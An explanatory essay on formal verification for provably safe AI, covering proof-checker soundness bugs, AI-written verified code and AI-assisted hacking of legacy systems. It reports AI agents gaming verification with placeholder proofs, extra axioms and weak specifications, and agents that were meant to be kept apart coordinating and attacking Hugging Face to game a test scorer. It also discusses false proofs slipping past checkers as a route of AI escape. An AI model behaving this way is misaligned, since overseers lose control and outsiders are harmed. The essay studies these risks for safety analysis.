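### Assumptions that turned out to be false

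Other proofs had good specifications but relied on inaccurate descriptions of the hardware. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attacks on modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its cache. A program can detect these traces by timing its own operations, and so recover data it has no permission to read.

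seL4's confidentiality proof has nothing to say about timing. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* is candid about this, and accepts that the model of the hardware leaves out some channels through which information can leak. The proof covers information stored in the kernel, so its conclusion remains true for the channels in the model. An attacker is free to use the others.

More ordinary assumptions can also fail. In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced fixes for two flaws that affected verified versions of the kernel. One let a program with certain permissions crash the whole system on some 32-bit Arm processors, and was present in every earlier version. The other could let one program interfere with another's value. Both flaws were in low-level operations for managing the cache and switching between programs, which the proofs assume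 work correctly.

A function in Verdi's verified code could crash a server. If another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory while listing the requests that server had missed. The proof assumed this memory was unlimited, much as Bentley's proof of binary search assumed integers of unlimited size. This could eventually have brought down every server in the group, an outage that keeping several copies is supposed to prevent.

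### Unverified code at the edges

Most of the bugs in the three distributed systems were mundane. Verdi's shim layer handled client requests correctly only if they arrived in one piece. It also deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's algorithms required a network that never loses or repeats messages, but its servers communicated in a way that allows both. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no shim-layer bugs.

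AI models now look for flaws of this kind. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes an attack on lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The blogger had Anthropic's Claude attack the code, after removing the proofs and documentation so that Claude wouldn't find out the code was verified and give up. Claude ran 16 testing programs for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs.

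No memory errors were found in the verified code, but a malformed archive could crash the program because nobody had verified the part that reads archives. Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, also had a buffer overflow caused by an integer overflow, as in Java's binary search.

This result is encouraging, but the proofs probably deserve less credit than the title suggests. Lean normally stops programs from overrunning memory, even if nobody has proved anything about them. One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. That theorem doesn't cover the kind of file an attacker would send, which no legitimate compressor would have made.

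seL4's proofs don't cover every version of the kernel or all of its code. The July 2026 release fixed a flaw that could let a malicious virtual machine, with help from the program managing it, take full control of the kernel on some Intel-compatible processors. The flaw was in a version that nobody had verified. A later release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of unverified code, and Anthropic reported a number of the flaws fixed in that release. The seL4 Foundation doesn't say whether an AI model found them, and it mentions no flaw that contradicted a proof.

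### False proofs that a checker accepted

Fonseca and colleagues also found a bug that could make IronFleet's tools accept any program, even one containing a false assertion. The tool that managed the proofs read only the first line of the prover's report. If the prover crashed, the crash appeared further down, and the tool reported success. The logical core of the verifier was sound, and the mistake was in the routine that read its output.

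In the summer of 2026, researchers found flaws in Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs (unrelated to an operating-system kernel). On 22 July, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Patrick Hulin had discovered the bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program alongside the kernel. An attacker who could do that already had cruder ways to cheat, and the bug did not affect Lean's recommended method of checking untrusted proofs.

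The next bug was worse because it also got past the recommended method. Ramana Kumar had used AI to help produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple sequence of numbers, and Lean accepted it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the bug, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In August, the developers fixed several more soundness bugs in Lean, at least one of which also affected the recommended method.

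A month later, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Its researchers had been using GPT-5.6 to review code when they found a flaw that let them make Lean appear to accept a very short proof of the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. This flaw was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text.

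Automatic solvers have the same problem. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced check that could make cvc5, a popular solver, give wrong answers about some cryptographic programs.

These bugs do not mean that ordinary Lean proofs are likely to be wrong, because a mathematician who makes an honest mistake will almost never write the strange constructions needed to trigger them. But provably safe AI relies on the checker to verify proofs from an AI that may be trying to get a false proof accepted.

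### An attacker who looks in the right places

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the good record of verified code to redundancy. A verified component can violate a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and a fault in the specification or the verifier hides that particular mistake, which rarely happens by accident.

An AI that submits both a program and its proof can easily match the program to a fault in the checker on purpose, by looking for a fault first and then writing a program to exploit it. Fonseca and colleagues note that the correctness of verification tools matters even more when the programmer is an adversary.

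Adding a second checker protects less against attackers than against accidental errors. If two checkers each miss one accidental error in 100, and their faults are unrelated, only one accidental error in 10,000 would get past both. But an attacker who knows one fault in each checker can write a single false proof that uses both faults. According to Lean, Kumar got such a proof past both checkers, even though the second, an independent checker called nanoda, didn't have the July bug. He used a different bug in nanoda.

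AI systems trained with Lean might learn to exploit its bugs without anyone intending it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a bet on whether they will. Max, who is betting that they will, argues that companies have strong reasons to train models on proofs that a computer can check, and that such training consistently produces models that cheat.

*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) shows that insecure cryptographic code can pass for verified code when the verification covers less than it appears to. A supplier who wanted to leave a backdoor could deliberately limit the verification in this way and still truthfully advertise that the product came with a proof.

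Still, verification leaves a defender much less code to worry about. An ordinary distributed system has hundreds of thousands of lines that could contain bugs, while all the known bugs in the three verified systems came from a few hundred lines at the edges and some proof tools. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for just those places, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A defender with a good AI could search the edges as thoroughly as an attacker and fix what it found before release. This works well for a bank, which can survive an occasional flaw, but it is much less reassuring for a checker that has to contain a dangerous AI, because one undiscovered flaw could let the AI escape.

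### Extending the proofs downwards

Advocates of verification mostly respond to such failures by proving more. The original *seL4* paper assumed that the compiler was correct. For some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled program matches the C code, so that assumption is no longer needed. While recently verifying a version of seL4 for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks, engineers found a number of the issues that the July 2026 release fixed.

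In 2020, Cas Cremers and colleagues added the counters and key installation to a formal model of WPA2, a Wi-Fi security standard, and used an automated proof tool to show that the repaired standard resists the 2017 attack. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that verifying the communication code would have prevented five of the 11 shim-layer bugs. Lean's developers promise more tests and more independent checkers, which would at least force an attacker to find more faults.

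Leaks through timing are harder to rule out. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes "time protection", which would stop one program from learning another's secrets by measuring delays. The group's researchers have tested mechanisms for this in seL4 and are now trying to define formally what it means for them to be correct. They are also modelling the hardware that translates memory addresses, a problem they say nobody has solved before.

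Even a proof of time protection would have to assume that the processor lets the kernel clear or partition every hidden store where one program might leave traces that another could detect. Only the chip's designers can know what those stores are. When seL4's developers finished their first proof in 2009, hardly anyone outside a few research groups suspected that a processor could leak secrets by running instructions on a wrong prediction, and the engineers who built the processors hadn't noticed either.

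## Whether AI can write verified software cheaply enough

seL4's developers spent about 20 person-years proving a kernel that would fit on roughly 150 printed pages. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs for nearly everything a dangerous AI could run on or act through, and even the more modest plan to verify infrastructure first involves millions of lines of code. Neither is affordable unless AI makes proofs far cheaper.

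### What a proof costs by hand

According to the developers' own account (Klein, 2009), seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and its proof has 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines, leaving out the code that starts the machine.

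Much of this labour went into invariants. The developers needed more than 150, many of which depended on one another. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. Whenever the developers added an invariant, they had to prove that every operation in the kernel preserved it.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that verifying seL4 took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code. At the same rate, the proof for a system of ten million lines, about 1,150 times as large as seL4, would run to 230 million lines and take about 23,000 person-years. Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. If 300 of them worked on it full-time, they would need about 77 years.

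The developers thought they could verify a second kernel in 6 person-years, since they now had the tools. That would reduce the estimate for ten million lines to about 6,900 person-years, but only if effort grows in proportion to size. That assumption is optimistic for tangled software. A system with ten times as many operations, and ten times as many invariants that each operation could break, requires proofs for 100 times as many combinations. Engineers can avoid much of this work by dividing a system into isolated parts, but the people who wrote most existing software had no reason to do so.

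The financial cost looks less hopeless. Heiser (2009) put the seL4 verification project at $6 million, or about $690 a line. Later slides, *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), give $400 a line for seL4, compared with $100 for a similar kernel without a proof and $1,000 for one with a high-grade security certificate. Even at $400 a line, ten million lines would cost $4 billion.

### How an AI writes a verified program

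*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025; Tegmark is a co-author) describes a simple procedure for getting verified code from a language model. A person supplies a formal specification with blanks for the code and the proof, and the model fills them in. A filter looks for known ways of cheating, then the proof checker runs. If the checker rejects the attempt, the model receives the error messages and tries again. Most tasks allowed five attempts.

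One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers, which the program receives as lists of 0s and 1s with the lowest digit first. The specification requires the answer to contain only 0s and 1s and to represent the correct sum. Given [1, 1] and [1], which represent 3 and 1, the program can return [0, 0, 1], which represents 4. The model may use any method it can prove correct.

The tricks that let a model pass a fixed set of tests don't work here, because the proof has to cover every pair of numbers. Confident explanations can mislead a human reviewer, but they have no effect on the checker. Unless the model finds a bug in the checker, as researchers did in Lean in 2026, it must prove the theorem or find a way to avoid proving it.

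A model can avoid proving its code correct in several ways. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof, and Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, accepts `assume(false)`, from which anything follows. A model can also add whatever axiom it needs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by copying the model's work into a fresh version of the task, rejecting unapproved axioms, and having another AI look for subtler tricks. The strongest agent tested still tried to cheat, and the grader rejected its attempts for this reason on 14% of the specifications that the agent failed to prove.

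A weak specification is harder to guard against because exploiting it breaks no rules. The specification for binary addition, for example, would accept [0, 0, 1] followed by a million zeros, since the value is still 4. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their specifications and found a few that had trivial solutions. In some cases an AI had dropped a condition while translating from another language, and in others the human author had left something out.

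In five cases, an agent in Vero exploited such gaps in a more benign way, by replacing a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. The code was correct, but a company that needed it to run quickly would have had to specify that too.

### Benchmark results

DafnyBench, the oldest of the main benchmarks, tests whether a model can restore the missing hints that the verifier needs to check a working program in the language Dafny. The best model in the original study solved about 68% of the problems, and the best single model has since solved about 89%. Bursuc and colleagues report a rise to 96%, but *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that this figure counts every problem that at least one model solved.

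Writing both a program and its proof is harder than writing the proof alone. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications, many of them for a single function, and tested ordinary commercial models on them. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass routine steps to an automatic solver, whereas a Lean user has to write more of the proof. The tasks varied between languages, so the figures are only a rough comparison of the languages.

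Real software has many functions that depend on one another. To test agents on such software, Ye and colleagues built Vero from 43 existing code repositories, which contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. Each agent had 90 minutes per repository. The best, GPT-5.5 on a high reasoning setting, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. There were ten repositories that no agent completed, even when it received working code and only had to write the proofs.

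The gap between 87% and 27 out of 43 matters because an unproved specification may mean the code is wrong. The agents mostly failed where they needed to discover an invariant that several proofs could share. Such invariants took up much of the labour on seL4. The programs were also small, with GPT-5.5 typically writing 65 lines of code and more than 1,000 lines of proof.

Developers may not need specialised AI to produce verified software. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an off-the-shelf coding agent outperformed systems built to prove theorems in Coq. This result supports ARIA's decision to stop paying for its own models. Agents have also produced larger collections of verified code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software, including cryptography, that agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for verification. The proof tool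 verified 49,280 claims about this software.

### A kernel in 102 days

The most impressive result so far is the verification of the kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified it in 102 days, using many Claude Code agents at once. xv6 had not been designed for verification, and the two researchers changed little except to fix bugs.

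The main theorem is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few permitted error messages. To prove this, the agents had to show that the kernel handles files, memory, interrupts, power failures and eight processor cores correctly. The proof is about the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6. One was an integer overflow, like the bug in binary search. If a user created too many links to a file, the counter wrapped around to a negative number, and the kernel could crash.

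| | seL4, by hand | xv6, with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code in the kernel | 8,700 | 6,657 |
| Lines in the proof files | 200,000 | 1.6 million |
| Human labour on the proof | About 20 person-years | At most 0.6 person-years |
| Labour for ten million lines at the same rate | 23,000 person-years | 840 person-years |

The labour figure for xv6 assumes that both researchers worked on it full time. AI doesn't account for all of the difference, because proof tools have improved since 2009 and the theorems are not the same. seL4's developers proved that every call to the kernel finishes, whereas the xv6 theorem about `echo` would hold even if xv6 never printed anything. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also haven't proved that secrets can't leak from one program to another. But their proof covers the start-up code and several cores running at once, which seL4's 2009 proof left out.

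The agents needed a lot of expert help. The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, which together were about three times as long as their paper. The agents could usually complete a proof once they had a clear specification, but they were bad at choosing useful concepts. For the file system, they described everything in terms of raw blocks on the disk, which made the specifications too long and fragile to use. They finished only after the researchers made them define files and directories.

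Agents also got stuck for days, adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. The researchers would discard the work and start again with a more precise request. One agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get around a bug it hadn't noticed. So far, AI has replaced the people who fill in proofs much more than the people who plan them.

AI may help even more with maintenance. Any change to xv6 moves instructions around in the compiled program, which breaks proofs throughout the project. Few human experts would want to repair thousands of lines of proof after every small bug fix. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times to match new versions of xv6, and a typical update took an agent 35 minutes and required two prompts from a person.

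### What AI proofs cost

The xv6 project cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented computers. That is about 45 cents per line of the kernel. At that rate, ten million lines would cost $4.5 million. But subscriptions have a flat price, which may be far below what the same work would cost if billed by the token (a short piece of text, often part of a word). The agents produced 235 million tokens and read 174 billion, mostly the same material repeatedly. At 15 cents per million tokens, a 2025 price for a cheap model, the reading alone would have cost about $26,000 before any discount for repeated text.

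At that higher price, ten million lines would cost about $39 million, less than the 840 person-years of expert labour would cost. Both figures are extrapolated from a single result by a factor of 1,500, and the results from Vero suggest that agents do worse as more parts of a system have to work together.

Some advocates of starting verification with infrastructure cite an estimate from the forum post *patching all security relevant open source software* that using AI to fix most vulnerabilities in open-source software would have a median cost of about $1.9 billion. The 90% range is $31 million to $168 billion, which is too wide to help much with budgeting. The estimate covers finding and patching bugs but not proving that none remain, and it leaves out the cost of human reviewers.

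Writing proofs would require more tokens than writing patches. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether models can fix real software issues with machine-checked proofs. Agents that had to do the whole job read about 438,000 tokens per attempt, while the unaided baseline used about 200,000. If doubling the tokens were the only extra cost, many companies would probably pay it for important code.

Companies could also use a cheaper check than a proof. *Specula* (2026) describes a tool that uses AI to write a simplified model of a program and runs a model checker on that model. Checking each of 48 real systems cost between $19 and $168, with a median of $57. The tool can find serious design mistakes, but not errors in code that the model leaves out.

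### The forecast of doctoral-level proofs

In July 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote in *Provably Safe AI* that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years. That forecast seems to have been right for mathematics. Bursuc and colleagues note that in August 2025 AI systems were solving five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In *Magenta* (2026), two AI provers produced machine-checked proofs for every problem in the 2026 AIME, an American competition for school students.

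Competition problems are much easier than research. Stronger evidence comes from a result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI announced in September 2026. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, was more impressed by the verification than by the result. OpenAI took 17 hours to verify the 166-page paper in Lean, and he estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours. He concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude. The saving in money is surely very large, but it could be much smaller than that, because he compares human labour with elapsed time on an unspecified amount of hardware.

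For now, the result is OpenAI's own claim. Even if Lean has accepted the proof, mathematicians must still check that the formal statement matches the theorem OpenAI says it has proved.

Goldhaber and Omohundro's suggestion that an AI might soon do a team's year of work in an afternoon has held up less well. Agents can verify many small libraries that quickly, as Vero shows, but verifying xv6 took 102 days with two experts in charge. A program's specification can run to thousands of lines, and often nobody has written it before, whereas mathematicians can often state a theorem in a few lines using definitions that everybody in the field accepts.

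### Turning requirements into specifications

One of the sample specifications in Vero requires that, for every account number and every ledger, creating a bank account that does not yet exist gives it a balance of zero. A program that set every customer's balance to zero whenever somebody opened an account would satisfy this specification. A bank would also need to specify that other balances stay the same, and what should happen if the account already exists.

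People rarely state such conditions because they seem too obvious. Ye and colleagues tried to work them out from each program's documentation and tests. For programs without formal specifications, an AI first drafted the requirements in ordinary language. A person reviewed the draft, the AI translated it into Lean, and the researchers reviewed the translation. The first review is especially useful because somebody who understands banking but not Lean can take part.

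A proof attempt will usually expose a specification that is too strict. During the verification of seL4, Heiser counted about 150 bugs in the specification, almost as many as the 160 in the C code. Vero deliberately uses this effect by letting an agent that can't satisfy a specification prove instead that no program could, or that two specifications contradict each other. Such proofs revealed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed.

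A specification that is too weak makes the proof easier, so the proof gives no sign that anything is missing. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, a cryptographic routine that derived keys incorrectly passed every check because nobody had specified the property it violated. Engineers can look for such gaps by running ordinary tests on the verified program. They can also break the program deliberately and see whether the proof still passes, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet.

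Kaashoek and Zeldovich also tested each specification by using it to prove something else. Their agents wrote specifications for hundreds of functions inside the kernel, and the researchers didn't have to trust these specifications. If the one for reading a file had been too weak, the agents couldn't have used it to prove that `echo` and the other programs behave correctly. Several specifications did turn out too weak, and the agents had to strengthen them.

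This method can't test the final theorem, because nothing further depends on it. At one stage, the agents had a theorem that files would survive a crash. It was true but useless, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents every time the computer restarted. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, which the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of it only when they asked an agent to archive the finished projects and it replied that this one wasn't finished.

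The description of the hardware can be wrong too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small tests on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 differences from their hardware model. In one case, the disk handled requests in order in the model but sometimes reordered them in the emulator. The researchers corrected the model, and the agents repaired the proofs.

### Who checks the specification

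If AI made proofs free, writing the specifications might not be too expensive. According to Klein, seL4's abstract specification took about four person-months, a sixtieth of the time spent on the proof. At the same rate per line of code, specifying ten million lines would take about 380 person-years. Large software companies could afford that for systems that millions of people depend on.

However, the comparison understates how hard it is to specify older software. seL4's developers specified a kernel they were designing themselves. The people who designed a hospital's record system may have left years ago, and the hospital's staff may rely on behaviour that began as a mistake. An AI can draft a specification from the code, but it may copy the code's bugs into it.

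xv6 had a good example. Programs use a command called `kill` to stop a process, which they identify by number. If a program gave the number 0, the kernel marked an empty slot in its list, and whatever process next used that slot died as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's internal rules, so an AI could have described it accurately and proved that the code matched the description. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed it while writing the specification because they knew what `kill` was supposed to do.

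Reviewers therefore need to understand both the formal language and the system's purpose, and few people do. They also have a lot to read. The final theorem about xv6 depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, more than two-thirds the length of the kernel, and on a standard 21,000-line description of the processor. Many projects could share the processor description, so reviewers wouldn't have to start over each time. The tools that ARIA is funding to reveal hidden assumptions could help with the rest.

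Developers will be tempted to have AI do the reviewing as well. Bursuc and colleagues already had a model compare each translated specification with the original, and it could catch crude failures such as a requirement that is always true. They still found mistakes when they inspected a sample by hand. AI reviewers will probably improve, but if one AI writes the specification and another approves it, the people relying on the proof are trusting the AIs again.

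## How exposed unverified legacy systems are to AI-assisted attack

Two experts took 102 days to verify a small teaching kernel, even with AI doing most of the work, so most of the world's software will stay unverified for years. In August 2024, in his first reply to Dickson's essay, Omohundro predicted a challenging period in which legacy systems would be vulnerable to attack. He thought sophisticated attacks still required rare skills, and asked how long it would be before teenage hackers could download an AI with those skills.

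His prediction will come true only if AI finds and exploits flaws much faster than people did, owners are too slow to fix them, and some systems stay in use even though nobody can fix them. In 2024, the claim about AI was mostly a forecast. By December 2026, there was strong evidence for it and good evidence that software maintainers can't keep up. There is much less evidence on how many systems nobody can fix.

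### Attacks on simulated networks

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023. In its simpler exercises, a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says no model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at expert-level exercises 73% of the time.

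Attacking a real company usually takes many steps on many computers. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at the first exercise, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also completed 3 of 10 attempts at a second exercise, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs pumps and generators.

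Both networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders, the models started with network access, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI has since built harder tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) gives the results of the hardest, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers didn't plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra captured it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

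AISI spent five months building its hardened cyber range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that cracking it took GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, perhaps for its fastest run.

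The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Zero Energy had automatic protection software, but nobody was watching for intruders. One Windows security feature was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

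But legacy systems are rarely in well-defended organisations with capable security teams. Zero Energy was small and lacked the old equipment that accumulates in real networks. Haigh also said it may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A hospital with twenty-year-old machines and nobody monitoring its network at night is probably an easier target.

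At $168 per network, an attacker could try a thousand networks for $168,000. This low cost also exposes small water companies, which could once hope that no skilled hacker would bother with them.

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that it was doubling every 8 months, or almost tripling each year. In February 2026, AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can't say by how much, because the two models completed nearly all of its longest tasks, and only six of its tasks took experts eight hours or more.

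### Old flaws in widely used software

The exercises use artificial networks, but Mythos Preview has also found flaws in real software. Anthropic reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance.

Many of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's model found were 10 or 20 years old. The oldest that Anthropic described was an integer overflow that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over the network. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* reports that the search that found it cost under $20,000.

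The OpenBSD flaw shows that software can work for decades and still be insecure, though people often trust old software because it has worked for so long. Decades of ordinary use had tested only the inputs that ordinary users send, and skilled reviewers had missed the one that triggered the flaw. Legacy systems contain a great deal of code that is about as old, and most of it has had far less expert attention than OpenBSD.

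Anthropic sells the model, so its claims need checking. Professional security contractors reviewed 198 of the findings and agreed with the model's severity rating for 89%. daily.dev's *Project Glasswing has uncovered 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that in a later review of 1,752 findings, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and rated 62.4% high or critical. If those findings are typical, most of the rest are real too, but many are less serious than the headlines suggest.

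### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI grades its models by how much damage they could do. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out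 of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI was rating its own model, and its published examples are weak evidence for a claim about "many" critical systems. A frightening rating can also be good publicity. But OpenAI had to limit access to the product because of the rating, and AISI's results three months later support the same conclusion.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

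AI agents have already broken into a real company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible to complete. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thinks their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

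OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes the agents as having escaped the company's control. OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to use unreliable AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. But OpenAI doesn't dispute that its agents carried out the attack.

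The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI hasn't released. Sol later failed every attempt at Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test. A model evidently doesn't have to pass that test to help break into a real company, especially when hundreds of agents share what they learn. METR found that the group reached milestones its members couldn't have reached alone.

OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. It later built a test of whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs without those safeguards, and Astra never did. These results are reassuring about attacks that nobody requested, but less so about people who ask an AI to attack somebody.

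AI companies try to refuse attackers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra turned down 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking. But anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

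If the gap stays the same, models as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, should become free to download between January and April 2027. This is a rough extrapolation from two models, but it suggests that the answer to Omohundro's question about teenage hackers is months rather than decades. Some attackers are already using AI. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, though it doesn't explain how much the AI contributed.

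### Why fixing takes longer than finding

Someone has to confirm that a software flaw is real and report it to the developers, who then have to write a fix that doesn't break anything else. Each owner of the software then has to install the fix to be protected.

The best evidence on the early steps comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the project's first weeks. Anthropic thinks progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them.

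In open-source software, far more flaws have been reported than are known to be fixed. An Anthropic update quoted in *Project Glasswing* (skybrian, 2026) gave Mythos Preview's own estimate as 23,019 flaws, 6,202 of them high or critical. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes, or about 6%, according to its public dashboard, as recorded by Openwall (2026). Maintainers had fixed a larger share of the flaws that Anthropic reported as high or critical, 75 of 530, or 14%.

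These numbers are from less than two months after the project began, so many maintainers had barely had time to respond. Still, they show people working at roughly their old speed while reports arrive much faster. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* notes that maintainers were already struggling with a growing number of bug reports, many written by AI.

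In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) finds it strange that developers have patched so few of the flaws, and thinks there is "something fishy about the data". He objects that Anthropic won't release the details and expects people to trust it. His complaint is fair. If many of the unpatched reports were trivial or wrong, the backlog would be much less worrying.

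The Glasswing count also stops when developers release a fix. Users remain exposed until they install it, and the fix itself can show attackers where to look. An AI as good as Astra at exploiting known flaws leaves users less time to install the fix. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days. A web browser that updates itself can meet that standard, but a hospital that has to test each update before installing it on a patient's ventilator usually can't.

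### Equipment that nobody can patch

Some equipment never gets a fix. Haigh tells organisations to take offline any legacy systems they can't scan, patch or monitor effectively. This is good advice, but organisations have strong reasons for still using such systems.

Machines often stay in use after their manufacturers stop supporting the software. A water company, for example, expects a pump to last for decades and replaces it only when it wears out. Usually only the manufacturer can change the program on the small computer inside, and the manufacturer may have gone out of business or lost interest in an old product. Even when an update exists, installing it may mean stopping a production line, and a bad update could break a working machine. It is therefore reasonable for a manager to leave the software alone, provided nobody attacks it.

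A device's owner may not know what software it contains. One of the flaws found through Glasswing was in wolfSSL, a library of security code that manufacturers build into many small devices. Open Source For You's *IBM Joins Project Glasswing Amid 10,000+ Flaw Discovery* reports that the flaw could have let attackers create convincing fake banking websites, and that the developers have fixed it. But a device with an old copy of the library is no safer until its manufacturer puts the fix into an update and its owner installs the update.

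Abandoned software has a similar problem. If the volunteer who wrote a library has moved on, there may be nobody to read a vulnerability report or publish a fix, even though hundreds of products still contain the code. An AI could easily write the fix, but somebody would still have to find all the copies and have permission to change them.

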